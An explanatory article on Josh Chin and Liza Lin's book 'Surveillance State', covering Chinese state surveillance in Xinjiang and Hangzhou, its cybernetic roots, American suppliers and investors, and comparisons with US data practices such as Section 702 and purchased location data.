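# Liza Lin and Josh Chin on Chinese state surveillance and Western data practices

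## What is "Surveillance State", and what does it compare?

*Surveillance State*, which St. Martin's Press published in September 2022, is a book by Josh Chin and Liza Lin, two reporters at the Wall Street Journal. It is about how the Chinese Communist Party uses cameras, phones and databases to govern. Chin and Lin compare China's western region of Xinjiang with the rich eastern city of Hangzhou, and also examine how American companies and police forces handle the same kinds of data.

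Chin, who comes from Salt Lake City, covered Chinese politics, law and civil society before he became the Journal's deputy bureau chief for China. The Chinese government expelled him in 2020, and he was working from Taipei when the book came out. Lin, who was born in Singapore, is a business reporter by training. She wrote about venture capital and AI as a correspondent in Shanghai and later covered technology across Asia. They explained how they divided the work in *The age of state surveillance*, a podcast transcript from The China Project. Lin covered the technology companies, the supply chain and Hangzhou. Chin covered Xinjiang, elite politics, Uganda and a facial-recognition case in New York. They shared some chapters, including the one on privacy. In interviews, each tends to speak from their own reporting. Chin mostly saw the coercion, while Lin went to the cities where people told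 her they liked the results.

Most of those interviews date from 2022 and 2023, with both authors appearing on the podcast Gaslit Nation as late as August 2023. But they did most of their reporting before the pandemic, and neither was living in China while its borders were closed, according to the NPR review carried by Michigan Public. Their first-hand picture is therefore largely of China between 2017 and early 2020.

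The book grew out of a series that the two led for the Journal in 2017. Lin was following investment in Chinese AI start-ups and noticed how much of it went to facial recognition. SenseTime, one of the companies raising money, had American backers and invited the reporters to its office. Lin described the visit to Barboza (2022) in *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its ‘All-Seeing’ Surveillance State*. Employees scanned their faces to get in. Inside, a wall-sized screen showed the street outside, and software drew a box around every pedestrian, bicycle and car and labelled it, down to the make of the car or the colour of a shirt. Staff mentioned social media companies as customers, then said the police were the bigger story. In Axios' *Beijing is creating a digital surveillance-based governance model* (2022), Chin said it was like walking into *Minority Report*, the 2002 science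 fiction film about predicting crimes.

The series moved to Xinjiang, home of the Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, after a friend of an editor in Hong Kong came back from there talking about checkpoints with iris scanners. Chin and a videographer, Clement Burge, expected the authorities to spot them at an airport, so they rented a car and drove in from the neighbouring province of Gansu. On one drive Chin got lost on a desert track, and police cars boxed him in. The officers told him that their cameras had picked him up and sent them an alert. BuzzFeed News published its story first, as Chin readily admits. Amnesty International's *The omnipresent surveillance state* lists both BuzzFeed's piece, from 17 October 2017, and the Journal's "Twelve Days in Xinjiang", from 19 December.

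### Surveillance states and surveillance capitalism

In the CBS News podcast *China's buildup of the surveillance state*, Chin defines a surveillance state as one in which governing is "driven by and really indivisible from advanced surveillance technologies". The definition needs to be this narrow because he and Lin start from the premise that every state gathers data on its people, since no government can tax or conscript people it knows nothing about. Chin mentions Roman surveys and the scholar James C. Scott, who wrote of states making their societies "legible". The book goes back further, to Babylonian kings who kept clay-tablet records of people and livestock around 3800 BC, a passage Neville-Hadley quotes in his review, *Inside the surveillance state*.

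Chin says Mao Zedong also wanted enough information to remould society, but had to get it from human informants. Lin says the intent was always there, and the ability arrived in the last 10 to 15 years with deep learning and chips fast enough to run it.

The definition is therefore a matter of degree, and it is unclear how much of China meets it. Xinjiang surely does. Lin told Barboza that elsewhere the system is all-seeing mainly in retrospect. Police can reconstruct what a person did and bought, she said, but she doubted that predictive policing had spread evenly across the country. Dobson (2022), in *The Mandarin in the Machine*, drew a similar caution from the book, noting that the government's data are scattered among thousands of agencies that communicate badly with one another. "Indivisible" may therefore describe the Party's ambition better than its daily practice.

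"Surveillance capitalism" is Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business model in which a company collects data on people's behaviour well beyond what it needs to run its service, uses the data to predict what they will do next, and sells those predictions, typically to advertisers. Zuboff, a scholar at Harvard Business School, explained the idea at length in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). A surveillance state in Chin's sense can use the same techniques, and even data from the same apps, but its aim is to maintain order and ensure its own survival rather than to earn revenue.

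### Xinjiang

Chin and Lin open and close the book with Tahir Hamut Izgil, a Uyghur poet and film director from Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Uyghur activists put Chin in touch with him in late 2017, shortly after he reached the United States. He first asked them to leave out his name because he feared for his relatives, but then changed his mind. Much of the story rests on his family's word alone. Lin told Chan (2022), in *The State of Surveillance in China*, that she and Chin checked what they could on trips to Xinjiang, interviewed the family repeatedly, and used only details that everyone consistently agreed on. Izgil has since published his own account in *One by One, My Friends Were Sent to the Camps* (2021). It closely matches Chin's retelling, but it comes from the same witness.

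In May 2017 a woman from his neighbourhood committee, the Party's lowest organ in the cities, phoned to say that the police wanted fingerprints from anyone who had been abroad. He and his wife, Merhaba, went to the station on the Monday. An officer sent them down to the basement, where they passed three open cells and what looked like old bloodstains. An assistant pricked his finger and dripped the blood onto a sponge in a small labelled box. A technician recorded him reading aloud from a newspaper for two minutes. He also had to roll each finger over a scanner, and the computer rejected any print that wasn't good enough.

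The face scan was the hardest part. He had to turn his head right and left, then tilt it up and down, at an even speed with two seconds for each position. Then he had to open his mouth wide. Any mistake meant starting over. He succeeded on the third try and Merhaba on the sixth.

In June the police took away Izgil's close friend Kamil, who had recently come back from a year as a visiting scholar in America. Izgil began keeping warm clothes by the bed and sturdy shoes behind the door, since he had heard of people going to the cells in their pyjamas. He got out with his family that year and took a copy of a form the authorities were making residents fill in.

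The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Population Data Collection Forms 人口信息采集表* reproduces it. The form has nine parts, with questions on work, prayer, passports, foreign trips and cars, and it ends in a score. Everyone starts with 100 points and loses 10 for each of ten conditions:

- being Uyghur
- being between 15 and 55
- having no job
- holding a passport
- praying daily
- having religious knowledge
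- having visited any of 26 listed countries
- having overstayed a visa
- having contacts abroad
- teaching one's children at home

Someone who met *n* of these conditions therefore scored 100 − 10*n*. A score of 80 or more meant "safe", 50 to 70 "average", and 40 or less "unsafe" (some translators prefer "trustworthy", "ordinary" and "untrustworthy").

*China Launches Racial Profiling Campaign to Assess Uyghurs’ Security Risk* describes a list, obtained by Radio Free Asia, that a neighbourhood committee in Urumqi circulated in July 2017 with scores for 13 residents. An 85-year-old man had exactly 50 points, having lost ten each for being Uyghur, holding a passport, praying daily, knowing his religion and visiting a listed country. One more deduction would have made him unsafe. A Uyghur of working age began at 80, so unemployment was enough to move a 29-year-old from safe to average. The other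 11 residents were rated safe, and nobody on this list was rated unsafe.

Answers like these went into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police system in Xinjiang that pools data on residents and flags people for investigation or detention. Chin told CBS News that a defence contractor built it, modelled on systems the American military uses to coordinate complicated operations. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examines most closely how the platform works. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it.

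The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, and devices that log nearby phones and computers. Officials enter the rest after visiting people at home, including details such as a person's height in centimetres and the colour of their car. The platform links all of this to the person's identity number and flags behaviour the authorities consider abnormal, such as using too much electricity, carrying a phone registered to somebody else, leaving one's home district without police permission, or using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. A relative's new phone number can also be flagged. The platform then prompts an officer to investigate.

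Officials used the results to draw up lists and decide whom to detain. Short of detention, they barred some people from leaving China, barred others from leaving their district or entering public places, and put others under house arrest. They sent people they judged unsafe to camps. Chin told Selinger (2022), in *A warning from China's surveillance state*, that detainees were kept in crowded cells and forced, under threat of torture, to learn Mandarin, study propaganda, swear loyalty to Xi Jinping and renounce Islam. Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates of up to a million people in the camps. The Chinese government maintains that they were there voluntarily, for re-education.

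Lin went further than the evidence when she told Barboza that a million people could be locked up "because an algorithm said" they might be dangerous. As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, much of the platform ran on simple if-then rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. The researchers had no access to the central system, which may be more sophisticated. But anyone can calculate the 100-point score by hand, and some of the arrests Izgil describes had nothing to do with computers. His cousin's mother-in-law went to prison, for five years, the family heard, because she had sat for a few minutes on the doorstep of a Quran reading six years earlier. She was arrested while neighbours were denouncing one another at compulsory political meetings. The technology made it possible to watch a whole population at once, but people chose the criteria and did much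 of the informing.

### Hangzhou

Hangzhou, two hours from Shanghai, is home to the internet company Alibaba and to Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras. The city government has embraced both as partners. Lin went there expecting all state surveillance to be sinister and came away less sure. Elizabeth Lynch noted in her review for Commonweal that Lin's chapter on the city, "Datatopia", is the shortest in the book.

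Hangzhou's best-known system is City Brain, which Alibaba uses to run city services from pooled camera and sensor data. To manage traffic, it combines video from road junctions with cars' GPS positions, keeps lights green for longer where traffic is heavy, and alerts the police to accidents. Lin told CBS News that Hangzhou went from the fifth most congested city in China to the 57th within a couple of years, though she named no source for the ranking. Earlier, she said, it could take her 40 minutes to move a mile. It is hard to say how much of the change City Brain produced, because a city's rank also improves when other cities get worse. Lin also mentioned that the subway was still immature in the bad years, so any new lines would have helped too.

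Her other example is a single case, in which a man's mother fell into a river on the outskirts of the city and somebody nearby pulled her out. The ambulance driver switched on a link to the traffic system, cameras recognised the vehicle's number plate, and every light between the pick-up and the hospital turned green. By Lin's account, she got there in half the time. Lin pointed out that the same kind of computer vision recognises faces in Xinjiang.

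A different system, City Eye, serves the *chengguan*, the inspectors who deal with litter and unlicensed street vendors. Chin and Lin got into its command centre and reported the local commander's numbers in a joint interview, China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022). Over six months, his street patrols found 2,600 potential violations, while the cameras, working day and night, flagged 19,000, about seven times as many. He kept staff watching the screens only because he would have felt bad about firing them. He gave no figure for how many of the cameras' flags were correct.

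Some of the good news from Hangzhou was untrue. State media had reported that facial recognition at a housing compound helped find lost children and old people with dementia. Lin spent a day there asking residents whether they knew of a family it had helped. A video of one such rescue was playing on a loop in the management office. Lin told The China Project that the woman at the counter said, "that was me. And we were acting." Lin concluded that the system does not have to work as long as people believe it does.

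Hangzhou also has the harsher kind of surveillance. Police there use facial recognition to look for fugitives and drug dealers, and police in wealthy cities generally use it to monitor newly released convicts. Before the pandemic, Lin and Chin told China Leadership Monitor, police outside Xinjiang closely tracked only certain groups in real time, including dissidents, while police in Xinjiang tracked everyone this way. Covid-19 narrowed the gap. Officials adopted Xinjiang's practice of closing all but one entrance to housing compounds, and phone-based health codes classified people across the country by risk of infection.

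Lin concluded in her interview with Barboza that state surveillance can be very seductive or very terrifying, "depending on who you are and where you are". Chin said nearly the same to Selinger, and a version of the line is in the book. Lin added that everyone has to weigh trade-offs between privacy, security and convenience. That idea fits a commuter in Hangzhou, who gives up some privacy and gets home sooner, better than it fits a Uyghur in Urumqi with a score of 40, who gives up far more and gets nothing back.

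## How does the Party's use of data differ from that of American companies and the US government?

Lin and Chin's book about Chinese surveillance also has chapters on American companies and police forces, which leaves it open to the charge of whataboutism. Kaiser Kuo, who hosted them on The China Project's podcast, suggested to Chin that some readers would see the American material as a way of diluting criticism of China, especially over Xinjiang. Chin replied that he and Lin wanted the most complete picture they could get, which had to include the system's appeal in places like Hangzhou and the American technology inside it. In Democracy Paradox's *Josh Chin on China's Surveillance State*, he said they wanted people in democracies to apply what they learned to their own countries, and that criticising China wasn't the book's main purpose.

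That answer is fair if the comparison is accurate, and most of it is. But Lin's best-known contrast, about who has to approve a police request for data, is too simple.

### Who buys the predictions

In *Surveillance State*, an interview by the anthropologist Darren Byler in Made in China Journal, Chin says that Alibaba and Tencent were inspired by Silicon Valley. Like Google and Facebook, they wanted to upend old ways of doing things and make a lot of money, but they competed for users differently. Daily life in China used to run on cash and maddening paperwork, and paying an electricity bill could mean an hour in a queue. The companies could win people over by getting rid of such errands, so they put everything into one app. Lin described Tencent's WeChat to CBS News as a mixture of Facebook, Instagram, Google and Amazon, with mobile payments added.

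An app like that also gives its owner a fuller record of each user. According to a passage Byler quotes from the book, Alibaba and Tencent have the same consumer data as Amazon, but also know who people's relatives are, what films they like and how much electricity they use. Chin says that once the companies could predict behaviour, they realised they could sell this ability to officials as a "behavioural crystal ball", which became a core part of their business. They had little choice, since the Party doesn't let a successful technology company last long unless it proves useful. The work also paid well, as China's domestic security budget rivals its military budget.

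This is what Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, with the state as an additional customer. Chin told Barboza that Silicon Valley invented the techniques, and that China differs in how thoroughly the state uses the results. But he names no contracts or prices in either interview, and "core" is a strong word for companies that most people know for shopping, games and payments. American agencies also buy commercial data, so the difference in customers is smaller than it sounds.

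### How much one government can see

Lin was struck by how concentrated access to data is in China. She told Barboza that many companies and agencies in the United States each collect their own data, while the Communist Party has "almost unfettered access" to all the data collected in China, including what companies hold. Chin added that China's telecom companies belong to the state, so the authorities can track a person's SIM card. In their joint interview with China Leadership Monitor, Lin and Chin also mentioned a central identity database with the name, age, address and photograph of every adult, which the US government does not have.

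Lin draws the same contrast with cameras. She told CBS News that government agencies, largely the police, own most of the cameras on Chinese streets, whereas many American ones are Ring cameras, which Amazon sells to private households. She put the Chinese total at about 400 million. In the Barboza transcript she says "half a million", clearly a slip, since she also told The China Project that there were more than 400 million. Chik, writing in the South China Morning Post in 2020, reported at least 200 million. Lin didn't say who had counted the cameras, so her figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

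Owning the cameras does not mean being able to search them all together. For ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed about 76,000 notices that Chinese government bodies published between 2004 and May 2020 seeking to buy surveillance equipment or services. The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent, or roughly twentyfold, between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. Central and local governments spent more than 14 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) in five years on a single campaign called Sharp Eyes. State bodies made most of the roughly 22,000 completed purchases that ChinaFile examined.

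This evidence supports Lin's account of who owns the equipment. But Batke and Ohlberg also found that coordination between the systems was "partial at best" and that it was unclear how well they worked. Chik reported that the technology was not linked nationwide, although the researchers thought it might be only a matter of time. The Party may therefore have a claim on nearly all the data without any one office being able to look through it. Even so, Batke and Ohlberg concluded that Chinese surveillance differs dramatically from other countries' in scale and execution.

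Their notices stop in the first months of the pandemic, and a notice shows what officials wanted to buy rather than how well it worked. In *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China’s Expanding Surveillance State*, Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 100,000 government bidding documents. They found that the authorities wanted to collect more digital and biological data than outsiders had known, and that phone-tracking devices were now everywhere. This is evidence that collection is broad, but it doesn't show how well the authorities have combined the data.

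Pooling data also makes leaks worse. In 2022, someone on the dark web offered to sell personal data on a billion people, which Lin said came from an unsecured Shanghai police database. Some police employees also sell surveillance data on the black market, according to a joint interview with Lin and Chin.

### Who signs the request

Lin told Barboza that police in both the United States and China can ask a technology company for a suspect's data. American police need a judge's approval first, but in China a senior police officer can approve the request, so police there face almost no obstacles.

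She is broadly right about the contents of an American's messages, for which investigators normally need a warrant. But prosecutors can obtain basic account details with a grand jury subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes one that the messaging service Signal received in October 2026. Signal keeps so little data that it could hand over only the dates when the account was created and last connected.

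US government agencies can get location data without a judge's approval by buying it. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to get location records from a phone company, in a case about 127 days of one person's movements. But the FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it was still buying location data from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). The same month, Cox's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (2026) described an internal government document showing that US Customs and Border Protection had tracked phones using location data from the online advertising industry. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had bought access to similar tools.

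It's hard to say how much data federal agencies buy, because they don't have to disclose it. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should make federal law enforcement reveal what data it buys and how it uses them. Agencies can only buy what is on sale, which is presumably much less than Tencent knows about a regular WeChat user. But Lin's contrast over who must approve access doesn't hold for purchased data, since a Chinese officer needs a superior's signature and an American agency can buy data without a judge's approval.

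Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder case because it involves judges. It allows American intelligence agencies to collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write the procedures for choosing targets and for searching what the agencies collect. A special court reviews these procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the agencies don't need a separate court order for each target. The government estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

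Americans who write to those targets have their messages collected too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the official counts of such searches:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figure has fallen sharply since 2022. In 2025 it was about a third higher than the year before, though officials said it had "slightly increased".

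Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because orders already in force stay valid until they run out, and the court had reportedly approved another year in March. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last day as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally have to show the court probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates want Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' data before it renews the law. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, were pushing in November to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.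 As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

A warrant rule would help only Americans. If the agencies target a foreigner in Singapore who has an American email account, no judge reviews that person's case under Section 702, with or without the reform. For that person, the American system is closer to Lin's description of the Chinese one.

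The more durable difference is what can happen after an order is signed. An American company can challenge a Section 702 order before the court, the agencies publish yearly counts, and Congress can let the power lapse, as it did in June. These checks have gaps. Two senators asked the government to publish the March order within 15 days, and it still hadn't appeared by late June. But Lin told The China Project that Chinese law doesn't restrict state security agencies' access to data, and they don't have to disclose what they take or when.

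### What the data are for

Chin thinks the biggest difference is purpose. He told Barboza that Israel uses quite sophisticated technology to track Palestinians, but its aim is security. For the Communist Party, security is only one aim. It also wants to shape how people behave and engineer society towards its own goals, an idea Chinese missile scientists were promoting in the 1980s. Lin told CBS News that the Party also hopes to spot threats to its rule early and so offer an alternative to democracy, since it lacks democratic institutions.

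American technology companies also shape behaviour. Zuboff argues that they nudge people towards particular actions because predictions are most reliable when the company helps make them come true. But a company usually wants a click or a sale, and it cannot lock up a person who declines.

The Party is much better at detaining people than at shaping how each of them behaves. Justin Kempf, the host of Democracy Paradox, pointed out to Chin that the camps in Xinjiang are a sign of weak surveillance, because police who really understood each person would not need to detain so many. Chin agreed, saying in 2023 that it is quite easy to control and terrorise people with this technology, but still very difficult to guide an individual's behaviour in fine detail, and that China probably lacks both the tools and the data to do so. AI has improved a great deal since then.

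The Chinese government does not give every citizen a single social credit score, Chin told The China Project, though many people abroad imagine one based on everything from their jaywalking to their friends. He said that there is no single system either, and that what exists hardly uses AI. It is mostly a patchwork of court blacklists. Someone who ignores a court judgment or doesn't pay a debt may be unable to buy a plane ticket, and in bad cases people who phone them hear a recorded message saying they are calling an untrustworthy person. The government originally intended something more comprehensive. Kuo thought foreign reporters had some excuse for their early mistakes, because local governments were talking up what their systems could do.

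State media also overstate what surveillance cameras achieve. Chin and Lin looked for success stories to put in the book, but kept finding that the reports, such as the staged rescue video in Hangzhou, were exaggerated or invented. This frustrated them at first, but they concluded that state surveillance is at least as much about propaganda as technology. Chin compares it to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a circular prison with a guard in a central tower. The guard can't watch everyone at once, but the prisoners never know when he is looking, so they behave as if he always is.

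Chin's best evidence that surveillance works as a panopticon is his own experience. When he landed in Tokyo after China expelled him, he felt an immense weight lift and realised how constantly he had wondered who was listening. But he was a foreign reporter, and the police really did follow him. He told Barboza that when he and Lin began their research, most people they met outside Xinjiang barely thought about surveillance. People who don't think about the cameras can hardly be changing their behaviour because of them. The panopticon probably describes life for dissidents, journalists and Uyghurs better than it does for a shopper in Hangzhou.

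### How each public came to see privacy

Chin told Democracy Paradox that for a long time Americans worried about the government collecting their data and hardly cared what Google or Facebook had. In China it was the other way round, and people got angry at companies.

Lin doesn't think this comes from a deep cultural difference. She told The China Project that nobody likes to be watched, but that Americans have had a legal idea of privacy since the 1890s, while awareness in China is recent and strongest in the biggest cities. She and Chin both note that people who are worried about their next meal have little time to think about privacy. Chin adds that the word for privacy, *yinsi*, was not in the official Xinhua dictionary until the 1990s. He thought it was added in 1997 but wasn't sure, and Kuo had always thought the story was a myth. The date is weak evidence, since people can use a word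 for years before a dictionary includes it.

The backlash against a streaming site changed Chin's mind about whether Chinese people care about privacy. The security company Qihoo sold cheap home cameras that could stream to the site, Water Droplet, and the default setting was public. Thousands of homes, shops and dance studios ended up on view, many probably without their owners' knowledge. The artist Xu Bing made a film, *Dragonfly Eyes*, out of surveillance footage, much of which he downloaded from the site. Chin at first took this as proof that Chinese people didn't care about privacy. Then a young woman's furious complaint, which mentioned footage of girls in dance classes, went viral, and Qihoo had to shut the site down.

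The search company Baidu had a similar scandal when its chief executive, Robin Li, drew a huge backlash for comments about Chinese users' data. Chin says Li boasted that customers didn't care what companies did with their data. Kuo, who used to work for Baidu, recalls Li making a milder claim, that Chinese people would generally trade privacy for convenience.

Chin expected the censors to suppress complaints like these. Instead, state media joined in, and the Party took the public's side against the companies. Lin says the national broadcaster readily ran stories about stolen records of people's taxi rides and shopping, but state media did not report the Shanghai police leak.

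Chin ranks China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 as probably the strictest privacy law in the world after Europe's. Lin says it would prevent, for example, an estate agent from scanning the faces of people who walk into a showroom to decide how to pitch to them. Chin says the Party redefined privacy so that it applied only to the private sector, but Lin notes that the law also holds government agencies responsible for leaks and poor security, with an exception for state security bodies. The book quotes Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law, as saying that the law leaves the government's access to data unchanged. Lin thinks the Party passed it because even a government without elections has to avoid mass protests.

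Chin sees an American parallel in the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The US government also argued that privacy mattered but security mattered more, and promised that its extra access to Americans' data would be temporary.

Covid-19 tested the Chinese arrangement. The health codes on people's phones also tracked their movements, and the wrong colour could lead to detention. At first most people approved. By November 2020 China had, by its government's own count, fewer than 87,000 cases and just over 4,600 deaths, while the United States was nearing 12 million cases and a quarter of a million deaths. Nearly everyone Lin and Chin spoke to said they would gladly give up a little privacy to live normally.

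The Omicron variant spread too fast for contact tracing, so the authorities used the technology to keep people at home instead. In the spring of 2022, residents of Shanghai, one of China's richest cities, were stuck in their flats and struggling to get food. Many Han Chinese were experiencing the harsh side of state surveillance for the first time. That November, a fire killed people in an apartment building in Urumqi, and locals blamed Covid barriers for delaying the firefighters. Vigils for the victims grew into the largest public defiance of the Party since 1989.

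Chin and Lin had underestimated this. In the joint interview, published on 1 December 2022, they wrote that it no longer mattered whether people disagreed with Xi Jinping, because he had the tools to enforce his will. Within about a week, the government dropped most of its Covid controls, and Chin later said the protests had helped bring that about. He also noted that although the people in the burning building in Urumqi were Uyghurs, almost all the protesters there were Han, because Uyghurs were too afraid to join them.

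In 2023 the Chinese government drafted rules to restrict facial recognition, and the final version took effect in June 2025. Chin thought the draft showed how suspicious the public had become, since Chinese leaders now felt they had to be seen limiting one of their main surveillance tools. He did not expect any of the rules to bind the government itself.

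## What did American research, technology and money contribute to Chinese surveillance?

In interviews, Chin usually explains the ideas behind Chinese surveillance, including the role of a rocket scientist who made his name in California. Lin describes the American machines, parts and investors. Her account is better documented, and some of the strongest evidence for it came out after the book.

### Cybernetics and Qian Xuesen

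Cybernetics, founded by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, is the study of how machines, living things and organisations use information to control what they do. Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* gives the example of a guided missile. Its controller takes readings of speed and pitch, signals the steering mechanism to correct the course, and takes new readings to check whether the correction worked, repeating this feedback loop all the way to the target. Chin told The China Project that the biggest application of cybernetics is modelling. With enough data on how pilots fly, he said, a gunner can predict where a plane will go and shoot there.

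Qian Xuesen brought these ideas to the Chinese Communist Party. According to the book excerpt in ChinaFile, he was born in Hangzhou in 1911, went to the United States on a scholarship and worked on classified military projects during the Second World War. At 37 he became the founding director of a jet propulsion centre at the California Institute of Technology. In June 1950 federal agents told him they had seen his name on a list of Communist Party members. He denied it, but the military revoked his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, customs officials seized his luggage and accused him of smuggling secrets.

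After two weeks in a cell, Qian spent several years under FBI surveillance, much of that time at home in Los Angeles reading about cybernetics. He published his own book on the subject in 1954. The next year the United States let him leave, reportedly in exchange for 11 American airmen captured in the Korean War.

The FBI's surveillance gave Qian time to study control, but he already knew Wiener's theories from his aerospace work, according to Palladium. In *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*, Wang dates Qian's interest in applying them to society to the late 1940s, when Qian belonged to an advisory group for the US Air Force. If Wang is right, the American military contributed more to Qian's thinking than the FBI did.

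In Beijing, Qian built China's ballistic missile programme almost from scratch. He also came to see society as the greatest engineering problem. In 1979 he proposed a computer network for storing and retrieving the public's ideas and suggestions.

California had already tried something similar in the 1960s, Chin and Lin write in the book, when the state asked aerospace companies to apply systems engineering, their method for managing complicated projects, to transport, criminal justice and welfare. Governor Pat Brown hoped that the know-how for reaching the moon would also get commuters to work on time. Almost none of the projects improved anything. Ida Hoos, a sociologist at the University of California, reviewed them and compared hiring a systems engineer to fix society with asking a hydraulic engineer to treat a heart. She concluded that people judge social systems by values that mathematics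 cannot capture.

Qian and his protégé Song Jian may never have heard of these projects. In 1981 they argued that "social cybernetics" wouldn't work under capitalism, because markets were too anarchic, but that planners could design a socialist society to correct itself. This doesn't answer Hoos, because a planned society still has to choose its goals, whereas a missile has one target and everyone agrees on what counts as a miss.

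On 15 April 1989, Qian published an essay that described China as a huge system with economic, political and ideological subsystems. If these stopped working together, he warned, society could slide into chaos and collapse. The reformist leader Hu Yaobang died the same day, and mourning for him grew into the Tiananmen Square protests. After the army crushed the protests, Qian's warning seemed prophetic.

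The following year he classed human societies as "open complex giant systems", along with the nervous system and the Milky Way. He did not think computers would ever be powerful enough to manage such a system alone. He wanted economists, psychologists and other experts to work with them, using large amounts of data to predict social change.

Chin and Lin see his influence in grid management, which the Party introduced in the early 2000s. Officials divided neighbourhoods into squares and gave each square a manager, who reported to the police, took photos and stepped in when trouble seemed likely. They also see it in Golden Shield, a police programme that combined internet filtering with a national network of police databases. The programme's plans included face and speech recognition, some 15 years before police used these technologies against Uyghurs.

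Yong and the book both probably overstate how much of this came from Qian. In *Engineering away dissent*, Yong calls him "effectively the father" of China's surveillance state, and the book says Party leaders made his ideas the "beating heart" of that system.

According to Palladium, Qian's ideas had a lasting influence on policing but very little success elsewhere. Song's computer model of the population, which drew on Qian's methods, led to the one-child policy. But a control system needs accurate data, and parents hid millions of births from the state. The approach was more useful to the police. In a 1983 campaign against crime, a patrolman in Beijing could report local troublemakers to his station, which could then arrest them pre-emptively and pass their names up the chain, mostly by phone. Scholars of what Qian called "legal systems engineering" acknowledge his influence, but Palladium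 stresses that today's surveillance has many other sources, some of them foreign.

Wang, a media historian at Peking University, traces Chinese cybernetics to Qian and other scientists who returned from abroad. But he also describes an opposite move towards local control during the Cultural Revolution, when neighbourhood factories and textile mills run by women made electronic components and even computers.

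Chin gave Barboza a more immediate cause, the crash of a high-speed train near Wenzhou in 2011. The Party lost control of the story as people online used the train as a metaphor for a society running out of control. After speaking to officials and government advisers, Chin and Lin concluded that this was roughly when the leadership decided to make technology work for it. Qian gave the Party a scientific reason to treat unrest as an engineering fault, but the police would probably have wanted a national database without him.

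### From whole systems to parts

Around 2000, Chinese police began holding large trade fairs to see what foreign companies were selling. Carnegie Endowment (2007) describes one in Beijing in November 2000 that drew about 300 companies from 16 countries. Lin told CBS News that Sun Microsystems, Cisco, Canada's Nortel and Germany's Siemens came to the early fairs, where companies offered products such as fingerprint databases and internet filters. The Ministry of Public Security formally proposed Golden Shield in April 2001, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Technology and Totalitarianism*, although Palladium dates the first links between police computers to 1994.

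Lin says Sun later helped China build its first national fingerprint database. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation, says IBM and Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, built the national fingerprint database. The companies may have worked on it at different stages. IBM told Kang that it never sold the Chinese government fingerprinting technology "in violation of US law", which is narrower than saying it never sold any.

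By the time Lin was reporting, American companies mostly supplied parts. She and Chin went through hundreds of Chinese government contracts to see what the surveillance systems were made of, and found that buyers often named the brand they wanted. They asked for a particular Intel or Nvidia chip, or for hard drives from Seagate or Western Digital. Those two companies and Toshiba control most of the market for cheaper drives, and Seagate and Western Digital adapted some of theirs for surveillance video. Lin said in 2022 that China had no chips of its own powerful enough to replace the American ones in facial recognition.

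In 2018 Lin and Chin also examined 37 Chinese companies that an industry association had recognised for breakthrough work on "safe cities", packages of cameras, software and a command centre for police and city governments. About half had ties to American companies. Lin called the ties supply-chain relationships, but one of the three names she gave Barboza, Silver Lake, is an investment firm, and another, SoftBank, is Japanese. Because the association had picked leading companies, the share among ordinary suppliers could be quite different.

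### Investors and the Entity List

American investors helped the Chinese start-ups grow. Lin names Fidelity, Silver Lake, Qualcomm and IDG as early backers of the facial-recognition company SenseTime. In her Commonweal review, Lynch says that American investment funds, pension systems and universities were still putting money into SenseTime and its rival Megvii in 2019, even though both supplied technology to police in Xinjiang.

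Lynch thinks this is the most convincing part of the book's case against American business. A company selling hard drives can say it doesn't know where they end up, but SenseTime's investors can hardly claim ignorance, because in 2017 SenseTime was proudly telling visitors about its work for the police.

The US government has tried to cut off such companies by adding them to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that Americans may not sell to without a licence. Lin says the first Trump administration was the first to use the list over human rights. In her view, this sent a clear political message about Xinjiang, but its practical effect is hard to judge. When SenseTime listed its shares in Hong Kong, it explained that the US had blacklisted only one of its entities, in Beijing. American companies could still sell to the others.

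(SenseTime listed on 30 December 2021. A photo caption in Barboza's interview gives 2022, but the interview appeared in September of that year, and in it Lin says the company listed "last year".)

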